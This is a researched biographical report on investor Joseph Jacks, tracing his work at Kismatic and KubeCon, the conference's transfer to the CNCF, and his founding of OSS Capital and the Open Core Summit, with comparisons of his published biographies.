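# Joseph Jacks: from KubeCon and Kismatic to OSS Capital and AI

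## Who is Joseph Jacks, and what did he do before Kubernetes?

Joseph Jacks is an American technology investor. He founded OSS Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm that backs only companies built on open-source software, and as its general partner he manages the fund and decides what it invests in. Before that he worked on the business side of Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, which Google released as open source in 2014. SiliconANGLE's *Open-source software will eat everything in its path* (2018), a profile published the month the firm launched, described him as the original organizer of KubeCon, the Kubernetes conference, and a co-founder of Kismatic, which sold Kubernetes tools to large businesses.

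The earliest jobs in Jacks's biographies are at four business-software companies. He recalls being at Talend around 2009. TIBCO, Enstratius and Mesosphere followed, probably in that order. Zonebourse, a financial data site, dates Kismatic to 2014. Fortune (2016) reported that the software company Apprenda bought Kismatic in May 2016. In mid-2016, KubeCon passed to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), the Linux Foundation body that hosts Kubernetes. Jacks then worked at Apprenda and at the storage company Quantum. According to a biography on Podbean, he next co-founded and led Aljabr, a data-pipeline startup. He announced OSS Capital on 1 October 2018 and held the first Open Core Summit, a conference on open-source business, in September 2019.

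### Open-source software as a business

Programmers write software as source code, readable text that a computer translates into a working program. Many companies keep that text secret and sell copies of the program or access to it. Open-source software has a licence that lets anyone use, change and share its source code for any purpose. The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, has defended the formal definition for more than 25 years, as its director recounted in *A candid conversation on The Changelog Podcast about defining Open Source AI*.

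Since anyone may copy such a program without paying, a company that writes one has to charge for something else. Customers save the licence fee, but they still spend money on expertise, integration and support, as the Eclipse Foundation (2026), which hosts open-source projects, reminds them. In an October 2018 interview on the podcast The Changelog, Jacks counted four ways for a company to earn its share:

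- Support and subscriptions. Red Hat gives its software away in full, holds back no code, and charges for help and maintenance.
- Open core. The main program is open source and some paid features are proprietary. Jacks regards this as a spectrum, since the paid layer around the free centre can be thin or thick.
- Hardware. Cumulus Networks distributed its Linux-based operating system through the makers of network switches.
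- Payment through a decentralised network. The storage company Storj was trying to tie what a developer pays for a service to what the author of the underlying open-source project earns. In 2018 this was still an experiment.

Another common route is to host the program and charge for access, usually called software as a service. Whichever route a company takes, very few users pay. In the same interview, Jacks guessed that between a fraction of one per cent and, at most, three or four per cent of a popular project's deployments turn into paying customers. He had only anecdotal estimates for this, but he thought a company could still become very large with so few users paying.

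Jacks calls such a business a commercial open-source company (COSS), meaning one whose product depends on an open-source project that it develops. Red Hat qualifies, but a bank that runs its website on open-source tools does not.

### Containers, and why thousands of them need a manager

A container packages a program with the files it needs to run and keeps it separate from other programs on the same machine. The underlying technique entered Linux, the open-source operating system, in 2006. It lets programs share one computer's resources without interfering with each other. For years, only firms such as Google and Twitter made much use of it. Then, according to Mesosphere (2014), the company Docker built container tools simple enough for ordinary developers.

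Containers need managing when an application runs many of them across many machines. Builders of large web applications now split each one into dozens, hundreds or thousands of small services spread over a fleet of machines, instead of writing one big program for one big server. An online shop might have separate services for search, stock and payment, with forty copies of the search service running on a busy evening and four at dawn. Each copy needs a machine with room for it. When a machine fails, its containers have to start again elsewhere, and the other services need the new location. Nobody can do this by hand for thousands of containers, so companies use an orchestrator, a program that does it continuously. In SiliconANGLE's *Kismatic center-stage on Kubernetes project* (2015), Patrick Reilly, Kismatic's chief executive, praised Mesos for letting an operator "treat your cluster of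 machines like a single compute resource".

Mesos and Kubernetes are both open source, and their functions overlap. Mesos pools the capacity of a whole data centre and shares it among other systems, such as Hadoop and Spark, which process large amounts of data, and Marathon, which runs containers. Kubernetes manages the containers themselves. It groups them into pods, spreads incoming requests among the pods and helps the parts of an application find one another. A company could therefore run Kubernetes on top of Mesos, and in 2014 Mesosphere was building a product based on that idea.

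### Talend

Most large organisations keep their data in incompatible systems, such as separate databases for customers and orders. Talend sold software that copies data out of these systems, converts it and loads it where it is needed. Fabrice Bonan and Bertrand Diard founded the company in 2005, according to Talend's own history, though DBTA's *Big Data Startup Talend Launches IPO* gives the year as 2006. Its free program, Talend Open Studio, let users draw the route their data should take on a screen and came with more than 600 ready-made connectors to databases and other systems, according to Bowen's *Getting Started with Talend Open Studio for Data Integration*. Talend also sold a fuller commercial version, which fits the open-core model.

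Jacks has given this job more weight than the other early ones, though less explicitly than some summaries suggest. Speaking to Rometsch (2021), in *OSS Capital's Vision for Open Source*, he said he "got super lucky early in my career" to work at a different kind of company, one that would not exist without an open-source technology beside it. He did not name the company in that passage. Later in the conversation he listed Talend among the publicly traded commercial open-source companies and mentioned that he used to work there. Antoine Buteau's *Lessons from Joseph Jacks* joins the two remarks and presents Talend as the place where Jacks first met this type of business. The inference is a good one. Talend is the earliest open-source employer that Jacks mentions, and on The Changelog he placed it "almost ten years ago", which means about 2009. (The transcript prints the name as "talent".)

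Jacks's role at Talend is much less clear, and neither interview gives a job title. He told The Changelog that he and Nick White had worked together there many years before. White later became the founding finance executive at Elastic, the company behind the search program Elasticsearch, and then OSS Capital's partner for finance. This is Jacks's own account, and White was by then part of his firm, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

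Talend did well enough to serve as an example for Jacks's later argument that open source can support large companies. It listed on the Nasdaq in July 2016, selling 5.25 million shares at $18 each for a total of about $94.5 million. *Big Data Firm Talend Prices IPO Above Expectations* (Clancy, 2016) reported the price on the night of the sale. The software company Qlik, which now owns Talend, retired the free, open-source version on 31 January 2024, blaming shrinking use and a lack of outside contributions.

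### TIBCO, Enstratius and Mesosphere

TIBCO belonged to the older, proprietary side of the same market. It began in 1997 as a subsidiary of Reuters, and its name stands for The Information Bus Company. It sold middleware, software that carries messages between other programs, so that a bank's trading and accounts systems, for example, can exchange information immediately. According to *recruiter* (2011), a post by an Eclipse User hiring for TIBCO, its customers included 47 of the world's 100 largest companies, among them FedEx and Delta Air Lines.

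Open-source companies tried to win those customers. Red Hat (2016) published a table matching TIBCO's products one by one with its own, and offered to move customers across at lower cost. This is a sales document, so the savings deserve some doubt, but it does show that the two companies were competing. Jacks would have seen integration software sold both by a company that gave away its basic program and by one that charged for a licence. He does not draw that comparison in his interviews with The Changelog and Rometsch, which don't mention TIBCO, and his biographies give neither a date nor a specific position for his job there.

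Enstratius was far smaller, a Minneapolis company with fewer than 50 employees and no venture capital, according to BCStrategies' *Hybrid Cloud Management Provider Enstratius Acquired by Dell*. Its software let customers manage applications from one place when they rented computing from several providers or combined rented machines with their own. Customers could use it as an online service or install it in their own data centre, as Dell explained when it bought the company. *Dell Buys Cloud Management Provider Enstratius* (Burt, 2013) dates the deal to 6 May 2013. Jacks's biographies name Enstratius as his employer and mention Dell only as the later buyer, so he probably worked there before the sale.

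Enstratius also had a central open-source project, Dasein Cloud, whose code it released in 2010. Amazon, Microsoft and the other cloud providers each expect commands in a different form. Dasein Cloud translated between them, so engineers could write an instruction once and send it to any provider. George Reese, writing for Dell two months after the sale, called it the "Open Source soul" of the company and counted more than 20 supported clouds. Enstratius was arguably also a commercial open-source company by Jacks's later definition, but when he told The Changelog which open-source employers had shaped his thinking, he named Talend and Mesosphere, not Enstratius.

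Mesosphere sold software and support built around Mesos. It joined the Kubernetes community on 10 July 2014, the same day as IBM, Red Hat and Microsoft, and promised a version of Kubernetes that would run on Mesos in any data centre or cloud. By April 2015 it had a commercially supported product, which the Kubernetes project welcomed on its blog (Kubernetes, 2015). Its larger successes came after Jacks had left. In 2016 the company opened the source code of its main product, the Datacenter Operating System, with more than 60 partners, and Mesosphere (2016) announced a $75.5 million funding round led by Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

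Of the four jobs, the one at Mesosphere leads most directly to Kismatic. Jacks recalled being "early on at Mesosphere, working around the Kubernetes community". If he was describing a single job, at least part of it came after Google released Kubernetes in mid-2014. Zonebourse's date for Kismatic would then leave only a few months for that part. That date is rough, however, since the same entry starts OSS Capital on 1 January 2018, nine months before Jacks announced the firm.

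### Comparing the biographies

Event organisers usually ask speakers to supply their own biographies, and three of those published for Jacks appear to come from one source. The 2020 text on the podcast site Sustain and the 2024 text at WordCamp US, a conference for web professionals, share whole sentences and a typing error, "vendor0neutral" for "vendor-neutral". PreAngel's *Joseph Jacks* has an earlier version with much of the same wording, so agreement among the three adds nothing to the evidence. The oldest account of his early jobs is a separate text on a 2016 conference page, Sched's *Joseph Jacks*. Another, shorter text accompanies a podcast episode, Metacast's *Trust, Automation, and Trade-Offs with Joseph Jacks* (2022).

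| Biography | Early employers listed | Work described |
|---|---|---|
| Sched, 2016 | All four | Consultant "on strategy assignments" at Mesosphere; no roles given for the others |
| PreAngel, undated | All four | None |
| Sustain, 2020 | All four | "Various sales, engineering, product and strategy capacities" |
| Metacast, 2022 | Mesosphere, TIBCO, Talend | Sales, engineering and strategy |
| WordCamp US, 2024 | All four | Same wording as Sustain |

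The versions differ most over Mesosphere. The 2016 version describes Jacks as a consultant there and specifies the kind of task he did. From 2020, the text drops the word "consultant" and lists Mesosphere as one of four employers, along with four kinds of work, without saying which work he did where. The two accounts can both be true, since the sales and engineering may have happened at Talend or TIBCO and the strategy at Mesosphere. But someone who read only the later text would think Jacks was on Mesosphere's staff, perhaps as an engineer. The 2016 wording deserves more trust because it was written closest to the time of the job, is more precise, and claims less.

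Other biographies skip these years. The speaker page for the 2017 KubeCon, Sched's *Joseph Jacks*, starts with KubeCon and Kismatic, as does the biography on Podbean. That is normal for a Kubernetes audience and no reason to doubt the earlier jobs. Copying between biographies has also spread at least one doubtful date. The WordCamp US version has Jacks leading OSS Capital "since 2021", three years after he announced it.

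Outside records confirm what the four companies sold, when Dell bought Enstratius and when Talend went public, but the evidence that Jacks worked at them comes from his interviews and these biographies. Nothing in the press coverage contradicts him, and the claims are modest, with no senior title at any of the companies. His exact posts and dates are unclear, as is how much of his work was engineering.

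## What part did he play in founding Kismatic and KubeCon?

Jacks was Kismatic's vice president of technology strategy, and his own biographies describe him as a co-founder. Patrick Reilly ran the company, and the press reports of its sale name Reilly rather than Jacks. The evidence that Jacks founded KubeCon is stronger. A reporter at the November 2016 conference called him its founder, although the CNCF credited Kismatic.

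### What Kismatic sold

In September 2014, Mesosphere bought Reilly's previous company, the database maker OrlyAtomics, mainly for its staff, and Reilly began comparing Mesos with Kubernetes. He found Kubernetes easier, as he explained in Mirantis' *Kismatic is readying an OpenStack-optimized Kubernetes distribution*, a profile from the first half of 2015. He and a co-founder, BC Broussard, wondered whether a new company could do for Kubernetes what Mesosphere was doing for Mesos. VentureBeat dates Kismatic to 2014, so they must have founded it within a few months of the sale. Jacks also came from Mesosphere, where he and Reilly may have met.

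Large companies needed someone to package Kubernetes so that it installed cleanly with sensible settings, and to help when it broke. Reilly wanted customers to have "a phone number to call". Kismatic's first target customers were in finance and entertainment. The company had seven people, including contractors, at the time of the Mirantis profile, and Reilly hoped to have 20 by June.

By July 2015 Kismatic was also offering plug-ins, small programs that add functions to a larger one. Kubernetes (2015), a round-up on the project's blog, listed what they did. One let administrators set permissions by role, so that a developer could restart a test system but not the live payments service. Others connected Kubernetes to companies' existing staff directories and to Kerberos, which verifies users' identities over a network. An employee who left the company could then lose access to the cluster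 at the same time. Kismatic also sold auditing tools, which banks and other regulated businesses need to record who changed what.

The plug-ins were open source and Kismatic charged for supporting them, so its business model was closer to Red Hat's than to open core. Kismatic also contributed a dashboard to the Kubernetes project, according to Apprenda (2016). But Google was by far the largest contributor to Kubernetes, and Kismatic could not decide what the project did next. Kismatic therefore only partly fits Jacks's later definition of a commercial open-source company as one that develops the project it depends on.

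Several companies were selling much the same thing. SDxCentral named CoreOS as the main competitor. Its product, Tectonic, combined Kubernetes with Docker and CoreOS's own version of Linux, and added a management console, a store for container images and round-the-clock support. Red Hat was building Kubernetes into its OpenShift platform, and Mesosphere had its own supported version. *Software Upstart Apprenda Buys Kismatic for Its Container Smarts* (Darrow, 2016) added Joyent, HashiCorp and Docker to the companies competing to manage containers.

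Kubernetes also threatened companies that sold additions to it. Network World's *Kubernetes community gathers for inaugural European edition of KubeCon* (2016) reported that in March 2016 Kubernetes developers planned to put identity and access management into the next version, which overlapped with the plug-ins Kismatic was selling. Asked about this problem for The Infrastructure Standpoint's *Insights from KubeCon EU 2016* (2016), Shannon Williams, a co-founder of the container company Rancher Labs, said companies should drop any code that Kubernetes makes unnecessary and move faster, advice that is hard for a very small company to follow.

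### Founder or co-founder?

The Mirantis profile, Apprenda's press release on the sale, and the Linux.com report *Apprenda Acquires Kismatic, Expands Kubernetes Support* all call Reilly founder and CEO. Darrow and VentureBeat call him chief executive and do not discuss who founded the company. Only the Mirantis profile names Broussard, and none of the five sources mentions Jacks.

In a press release of 26 April 2016, the CNCF (2016) quoted Jacks as Kismatic's vice president of technology strategy. His Sched biography for CloudNativeDay, a conference the CNCF held that August, described him as "co-founder". Console (2022) used both titles, introducing him as "co-founder and VP of Technology Strategy".

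The silence of the earlier reports is weak evidence, since reporters covering a small startup usually speak to the chief executive and may never ask who else was there at the start. The August 2016 biography is better evidence than its late date suggests. It appeared on the website of a CNCF event while Jacks was working at Apprenda alongside Reilly, who sat on the CNCF's governing board, so a false claim would have been easy to spot.

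Later biographies credit Jacks with a larger role. The early version on PreAngel describes him as "building Kismatic" during this period, while the 2020 text on Sustain has "founding and building Kismatic", as does WordCamp Asia's *Joseph Jacks (JJ)*. That passage mentions neither Reilly nor Broussard, so a reader could easily take Jacks for the only founder. It is fairest to describe Jacks as one of Kismatic's co-founders and Reilly as the company's leader.

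### San Francisco and London

The first KubeCon took place at the Palace Hotel in San Francisco from 9 to 11 November 2015, less than four months after Kubernetes reached version 1.0. Tickets covered two days of talks, with optional workshops and a "hack day" of shared programming on the third (KubeCon, 2015). Brendan Burns, a Google engineer who co-founded the Kubernetes project, gave the opening speech (Lowe, *Kubecon Liveblog*, 2015).

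Another of the project's founders, Joe Beda, opened the second day. He argued that "microservices" was a fashionable name for the old practice of breaking a large application into manageable parts, according to O'Dwyer (2015), who was there. The rest of that day's programme consisted mostly of 20-minute talks in a single ballroom (KubeCon, 2015). Engineers from the music service SoundCloud described their move to Kubernetes, and other speakers covered running it on Amazon's cloud and using it to release software automatically.

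Attendance is uncertain. Red Hat (2015) expected "hundreds" of people a week beforehand. On the ticket page for the next event, KubeCon (2016), the organisers called this one "sold-out" but gave no number.

That next conference was in London on 10 and 11 March 2016. Network World put attendance at about 500, while Sebastien Goasguen's slides, *Kubernetes kubecon-roundup*, give 350. Both are round numbers, but the higher one is probably more accurate, because Network World published it two weeks after the event and Goasguen was looking back from the following conference, in November.

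More organisations already using Kubernetes spoke in London, including the Met Office and the publisher Pearson. Eric Lewis of the New York Times described how the newspaper had first given its developers whole servers, then let them set up applications with the automation tool Chef, and finally moved to containers and Kubernetes.

### Who organised KubeCon?

Google sent speakers to both conferences and was a top-level sponsor in London, as it announced in Kubernetes' *KubeCon EU 2016* (2016), but it did not run them. Novotny (2016), who managed Google's relations with the Kubernetes community, identified the organiser as KubeAcademy, LLC, "a community-driven group of developers". Two months later the CNCF wrote that Kismatic had originally organised KubeCon. Jacks's 2017 biography on Sched describes him as "the founder and original organizer".

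These accounts can all be true. According to Console, Jacks founded KubeAcademy, and he was at Kismatic when the CNCF took over the conference. He may have set up KubeAcademy as a separate legal entity for the event while Kismatic supplied the staff and perhaps the money. It is unclear who owned KubeAcademy or who would have covered any loss from the first conference.

Jacks's claim also has support outside his biographies. SiliconANGLE's *Kubernetes pioneers raise $8.5 million in bid to make containers enterprise-ready* (November 2016), a report mainly about another company, called him "conference founder". SiliconANGLE's video unit was a paid media partner at the event and had interviewed him there, so the description may have come from Jacks or the organisers. Still, the report appeared only a year after the first KubeCon, when many of the people involved could have objected.

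Jacks had help with KubeCon. A programme committee chose the talks, and the notes to Sourcegraph's podcast episode with a Google engineer, *Kelsey Hightower, Kubernetes and Google Cloud*, list Jacks, Reilly and Kismatic straight after KubeCon. The notes are only a set of links and don't show what each contributed. It is reasonable to call Jacks the founder if that means the person who started and led the conference, and his August 2016 biography still listed him as its chair.

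### Why the conference went to the CNCF

Kismatic had a conflict of interest in organising KubeCon, because it sold support for Kubernetes and its competitors were speaking at the conference. A neutral host made more sense if KubeCon was to be the main meeting for everyone who worked on Kubernetes.

Kubernetes had the same problem with Google. Other cloud companies had reason to hesitate before building products on a project a rival controlled. Beda told InfoQ that in the first year the founders heard complaints about Kubernetes's close ties to Google, and concluded that it needed "some sort of vendor-neutral governance". He gave most of the credit for arranging this to his colleague Craig McLuckie. Twenty-two organisations, including Google, Docker and CoreOS, founded the CNCF in July 2015, and in March 2016 it accepted Kubernetes as its first project. Google handed over the rights to the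 code, and the foundation announced an elected technical committee with members from six organisations.

Six weeks later, on 26 April 2016, the CNCF announced that Kismatic had donated KubeCon "as part of the Kubernetes project transfer" and that the foundation would run all future KubeCons. (Jacks's 2017 biography dates the donation to "mid-2016", which is slightly late.) The programme committee stayed in place, and the next KubeCon would share a venue with CloudNativeCon, a new event covering the foundation's other projects.

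Jacks gave his reasons in the same press release, saying that with the CNCF as host, the most important technologies could advance through "cross-company and cross-industry collaboration". His argument, which did not mention Google, depends on independence from any one supplier, because competitors are more willing to work together on something none of them controls.

That November, Jacks told SiliconANGLE that Kubernetes was the "Linux kernel" of distributed systems, meaning programs that run across many machines. Companies such as Red Hat package the kernel, which is the core of Linux, and sell support while sharing the work of developing it. Jacks expected the same to happen with Kubernetes. He was in this business himself, so neutral governance suited Kismatic and later Apprenda as well as the wider community. Kismatic also kept some influence, because Reilly had a seat on the foundation's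 governing board.

The first KubeCon under the new host, in Seattle in November 2016, had 108 sessions and 38 sponsors. The CNCF (2016) counted more than 1,000 attendees, while SiliconANGLE reported 1,500. In November 2024, more than 9,000 people attended the first day of the North American conference in Salt Lake City, according to the CNCF. By then the foundation had over 200 projects, and AI was one of the day's two main themes.

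### The sale to Apprenda

Apprenda bought Kismatic on 19 May 2016, about three weeks after the donation. The companies did not disclose the terms. Darrow's sources said Kismatic had raised venture capital in the "seven figure" range, but that gives little idea of what Apprenda paid.

Apprenda was based in Troy, New York, had 120 employees and had never bought a company before. Its software helped large businesses move older applications, especially Windows ones, to the cloud. Apprenda had decided in March to use Kubernetes to manage containers, and had met Kismatic's staff while comparing the alternatives. Sinclair Schuller, Apprenda's chief executive, gave the staff's expertise as a main reason for buying Kismatic. The deal also gave Apprenda an office in San Francisco and a support business for companies that ran Kubernetes without the rest of Apprenda's software.

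Reilly became Apprenda's chief technology officer, and Jacks became a senior director. In August 2016, Jacks's biography described his work as product, strategy and marketing. By November, he was senior director of product management for Kubernetes platform engineering, according to SiliconANGLE. Apprenda was by then using the Kismatic name for a new set of tools.

Apprenda lasted about two more years. The investment company Safeguard Scientifics reported in its *Form 10-Q* (2018) that Apprenda had decided to discontinue operations. Safeguard took a charge of $6.6 million and valued its remaining stake at zero.

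This is hard to reconcile with the biographies on Sustain and WordCamp Asia, which state that the French technology company Atos later acquired Apprenda. The PreAngel version mentions only Apprenda's purchase of Kismatic, so someone probably added the Atos claim afterwards. In May 2017, Atos did launch a cloud service that used Apprenda's software, and it called the arrangement a "strategic partnership" (Atos, 2017). Atos might also have bought the software or hired some of the staff when Apprenda closed, and someone could have loosely described that as an acquisition. But Safeguard's write-off makes it unlikely that Atos bought Apprenda as a healthy business.

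### Quantum and Rook

Jacks had left Apprenda well before it closed. By the 2017 KubeCon, he had also finished a stint as an entrepreneur in residence at Quantum, a temporary post for someone developing or looking for a new business. His role at Quantum was to help with Rook, an open-source storage project for Kubernetes.

Rook dealt with a weakness that people had complained about at the London conference. Restarting a failed container elsewhere works well for a program that stores no data, but a replacement database needs the same identity and records as the original. Rook runs a storage system inside the cluster and keeps copies of the data on several machines, so a new container can continue from where the old one stopped.

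Like KubeCon, Quantum's project Rook went to the CNCF, where it was the first storage project. Jacks's biographies say only that he helped or supported Rook, not that he started it or wrote its code. The later ones add that he has been involved with the CNCF since its beginning "at the board level, in various committees and as an advisor". They name no seat or committee, and in 2016 the board member from Kismatic was Reilly. By the 2017 conference, Jacks had co-founded a startup that he had not yet named in public, probably Aljabr.

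## Why did he found OSS Capital and the Open Core Summit, and how does the firm invest?

Jacks founded OSS Capital because he had spent years studying companies built on open-source software and thought they needed an investor who backed nothing else. A year later, he started the Open Core Summit to bring the founders of these companies together and explain their business to outsiders. OSS Capital usually invests when a company is just starting. By late 2024, it had raised three funds of about $50 million each.

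### From Aljabr to a venture fund

Aljabr's data pipelines collected data, processed it in steps and delivered the result. The programme entry for *$70B+ Open Source Software Paradox*, a 2018 talk by Jacks and Talwar, lists Jacks under Aljabr in the title and as co-founder of a "Stealth Startup" below it. Aljabr was therefore almost certainly the startup he had left unnamed in 2017. The company "ultimately went nowhere", according to TechCrunch's *Joseph Jacks bets on open source startups*, an October 2024 profile. It is unclear when it closed. CROSS's *How the Intersection of Open Source and Business Will Form the Basis*, a notice for an October 2019 university lecture, still listed Jacks as its co-founder a year after he had announced the fund.

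Around the time of Aljabr, Jacks began writing a series of blog posts about open-source companies. He told TechCrunch that the posts eventually led to the fund, which "wasn't a big grand plan", and that he had no investing experience.

Jacks drew on the same research for the March 2018 talk, which he gave in Sonoma, California, with Varun Talwar, a product manager at Google. They looked at data on about 30 businesses that each earned more than $100 million thanks to open source, including how much venture capital the businesses had raised, how many people they employed and which licences they chose. They also discussed why cloud providers such as Google release open-source software, which is partly to influence the tools developers use.

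Jacks kept a public spreadsheet of such companies. To qualify, a company needed $100 million in yearly revenue or $25 million in a single quarter, roughly the size at which it could go public. The list had 37 entries in October 2018. Jacks told The Changelog that only six or seven companies would have qualified four years earlier.

The growth is impressive, but the index includes only companies that succeeded, so it cannot show how many others tried the same approach and failed, or whether open source improved their chances. This matters because Jacks used the index to choose investments. In the early 2019 question-and-answer session *I'm Joseph Jacks, founder of OSS Capital, ask me anything!*, a reader asked how he judged a startup, and he pointed to the index.

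His category was also broader in practice than his usual definition suggests. On its website in 2018, the firm counted as commercial open-source any company that relied heavily on an open-source project, built one, or both. Jacks therefore included GitHub, although Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, had created its central technology, Git. A reader of the question-and-answer session objected that GitHub keeps its own code closed.

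GitHub's sale to Microsoft was one of several large deals that made 2018 seem a good year to start the firm. Jacks put the year's total for such deals, including stock market listings, at more than $30 billion by mid-October. IBM's $34 billion offer for Red Hat came at the end of that month, too late to have prompted the firm's launch, but Antoine Buteau reports that Jacks found it encouraging while raising money.

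### Why a few paying users may be enough

The fund's central claim is that open-source software creates "orders of magnitude more value than any constituent can capture". For Jacks, the constituents include a program's authors, the companies built on it and the cloud providers that rent it out. Anyone can install the program without asking, so it spreads at almost no cost to its maker. A proprietary company has to find its first customers one by one and negotiate an agreement with each. Jacks suggested on The Changelog that a mathematical constant might describe the gap between value created and value captured, but he said nobody could calculate it precisely. His claim is plausible, but it isn't based on a measurement.

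The same goes for his guess that at most 3 or 4 per cent of deployments lead to a paying customer. A company could grow large on an even lower rate. Suppose a program has one million deployments and 0.5 per cent of them produce a customer. If each of those 5,000 customers pays $20,000 a year, the company earns $100 million a year and qualifies for Jacks's index.

The result depends heavily on the number of deployments. With 100,000 deployments and the same conversion rate, the company would have 500 customers and need $200,000 from each. The rate is also hard to interpret because it compares customers with deployments. A bank that runs the program in 200 places and buys one contract counts as one customer and 200 deployments, so the share of *organisations* that pay may be much higher.

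Jacks told Console that the free program does 99 per cent or more of what most people need, and they will never pay. Other users, he said, work in organisations that depend on the program and want to connect it to an old mainframe or database, monitor it, or control who can use it. They will pay for those additions, which Jacks thinks need not be open source.

This also changes what an investor should expect from the early years. Jacks said that investors putting $20 million into an ordinary software company might look for a certain amount of revenue, while in an open-source company they might look for five million more users. That gives a project time to spread, but investors must wait longer to learn whether anyone will pay.

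### Heather Meeker and the licensing problem

Jacks told The Changelog that open-source companies differ most from other companies in legal matters. Open-source licences were already fairly standard, with many projects choosing Apache 2.0 or MIT. Contracts for paid features were not standardised, so each company had its lawyers write one from scratch. Startups selling proprietary software had an easier time. The startup programme Y Combinator, for example, gave its companies a template sales agreement.

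Heather Meeker, a lawyer who had helped write version 2.0 of the Mozilla Public License, joined OSS Capital at the start to work on this. The founding group also included Nick White, who handled finance, and Kevin Wang, head of the licence-checking company FOSSA, as an adviser. Bruce Perens, one of the people who launched the term "open source" in 1998, later became a partner. One of the firm's four published 15-year goals was to agree on best practices for commercial licences.

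Meeker's work soon drew the firm into a dispute. In 2018 she wrote the Commons Clause, which a company can add to an open-source licence to stop others from selling the software. FOSSA published it, and Redis, a database company worried about cloud providers, applied it to some of its code. Software with this restriction is "source-available" rather than open source in the usual sense, because people can read the code but the licence limits what they may do with it.

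Jacks called the clause "a good building block" but rejected Redis's reason for using it. He thought it was wrong to try to stop cloud providers from making money from open-source software, since they have no legal duty to give anything back and bring the software to millions of customers. He thought companies should compete with them by offering a better product.

The firm's investment rules follow Jacks's view more than the clause. He told Rometsch that OSS Capital had turned down companies that called themselves open source but had used only source-available licences from the beginning. According to Buteau, the firm also asks for consent rights, which let it block a company from changing the licence of its core program. Jacks argues that such a change can break the trust of the program's users. Consent rights give users some indirect protection, but users have no vote, and OSS Capital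 can still agree to a change.

### Three funds and a delayed fourth

The first fund took nearly three years to reach $52 million, and almost all the money arrived in 2021, after a difficult 2019 and 2020. Private Equity International's *OSS Capital overview* shows a fund closing in May 2021, which fits this account if that was the first fund. Jacks partly credits timing, since 2021 was a boom year for technology investment. He had already made about ten investments by October 2018, before most of this money arrived. He did not explain how he paid for them, and the sums were probably small.

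By October 2024 the firm had three funds and had made about 80 investments. Most of its limited partners were individuals, many of them founders of open-source companies. They included Bob Young of Red Hat, Eliot Horowitz of MongoDB and Matt Mullenweg, whose company Automattic was the largest corporate investor. Jacks said he had not tried hard to attract foundations or university endowments and preferred people who had built such companies.

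Altss' *OSS Capital*, a directory profile updated in June 2026, lists Jacks as the only investing principal and says there is no committee. TechCrunch also described him as the sole general partner. But the firm's website has given Meeker different titles. A copy from April 2024 lists her as "General Partner", while *OSSC for an open future*, from that October, lists her as "Founding Partner". In 2026, F4 Fund listed her as "Founding Portfolio Partner", alongside product and sales specialists who advise the companies.

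Jacks planned to close a fourth fund by early 2026, but he seems to have missed that date. In late November 2026, Private Equity International still listed three closed funds and one that had been raising money since August 2025. The firm does not disclose its total assets. Its three closed funds were about $50 million each, so it has probably raised around $150 million, plus whatever it collected separately for single large investments. It is unclear how many new companies it has backed since 2024.

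OSS Capital's focus has also widened a little. In October 2024 Jacks announced that the firm would become a registered investment adviser, which is more strictly regulated in the US, because of its cryptocurrency investments. (Altss dates the registration to 2022, but TechCrunch reported the announcement in the week he made it.) He denied that he was "diversifying into crypto", but the firm had put $40 million, a large sum compared with its three funds, into three ventures in that area, including the AI network Bittensor.

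### What the firm backs

OSS Capital mostly invests at the seed stage, a startup's first substantial round of outside funding. In a post linked from the notes to *open is the way*, a July 2024 interview on The Changelog, Jacks counted 37 rounds he had led as a company was being set up, with OSS Capital as its first investor. According to the firm's profile on Populer, *OSS Capital*, it has invested in more than 40 "founding seed rounds", usually while the company was being set up. Both figures can be right if a few of the companies already existed when OSS Capital invested.

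In 2018, Jacks expected open source to spread first through infrastructure, the software that other programs run on, and only later through office and consumer applications. But many of the companies TechCrunch chose as examples make applications, and each has a well-known proprietary rival.

| Company | Purpose | Proprietary rival |
|---|---|---|
| Formbricks | Surveys | Qualtrics |
| AppFlowy | Notes and documents | Notion |
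| Plane | Project tracking | Jira |
| Cal.com | Scheduling | Calendly |
| Hoppscotch | Testing connections between programs | Postman |
| OpenBB | Financial research | Bloomberg Terminal |

The Org, a staff directory, dates OSS Capital's investments in Cal.com, Hoppscotch and OpenBB to 2021, the year the firm finished raising its first fund. OpenBB raised $8.5 million in a round led by OSS Capital six months after the project began. Its chief executive, Didier Lopes, said the firm helped him decide what to charge for and introduced him to other investors, including Bob Young. Executives from Elastic and GitLab later joined OpenBB's advisory board.

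Jacks told Rometsch that when choosing companies, he looks at founders' motives and whether their commitment to open source is genuine. He was wary of closed-source companies that wanted to publish their code because growth had slowed, and said they were mistaken to expect a "magic bullet". He had been less cautious in an early 2019 answer on DEV, an online community for programmers and his firm's first announced investment. There he listed "renewed growth" first among the reasons for opening a product, and thought the case became "quite compelling" in almost every situation.

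The firm sometimes invests again as a company grows. In 2023 it led a later round for W4 Games, which sells products and services for the open-source game engine Godot. For some larger investments it sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate entity that holds a stake in one company.

Evidence of returns is limited. In 2022, Shopify bought Remix, a company in the firm's portfolio that makes tools for building websites. Jacks called this "a small outcome" that returned a few times the firm's money. Shopify's founder, Tobias Lütke, is one of OSS Capital's backers, so the buyer may have had a tie to the firm, though it is unclear whether he had invested by then. Seed investments often take a decade to pay off, and most of the firm's are much younger.

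Jacks also thinks commercial open-source companies have raised too much money. The firm estimates that the leading ones needed more than $300 million in venture capital on average to pass $100 million in annual revenue. On its website in April 2024, the firm set a goal of reaching that revenue with 30 to 50 per cent of the usual funding. A later version of the page, *For an Open Future*, lowered the range to 10 to 30 per cent and moved the target date for inspiring a billion people to create open-source technology from 2030 to 2035.

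In 2021 OSS Capital announced an exchange-traded fund that would let the public buy a bundle of shares in listed open-source companies. The Reasoning Show named Nasdaq as the partner and that summer as the launch date. Later profiles of the firm do not mention the fund, so the plan seems not to have gone ahead.

### The Open Core Summit

According to Buteau, Jacks credits Marco Palladino, a co-founder of the software company Kong, with the original idea for the summit. Unlike KubeCon, which had been about one technology, the Open Core Summit was about running a business, and Jacks wanted founders of companies such as MongoDB and Elastic to explain how they had done it.

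The first summit took place in San Francisco on 19 and 20 September 2019. About 1,000 people registered and slightly fewer came. It cost $1 million, including $200,000 for food. According to Jacks's biography for WordCamp Asia, it had about 100 speakers and 40 major sponsors.

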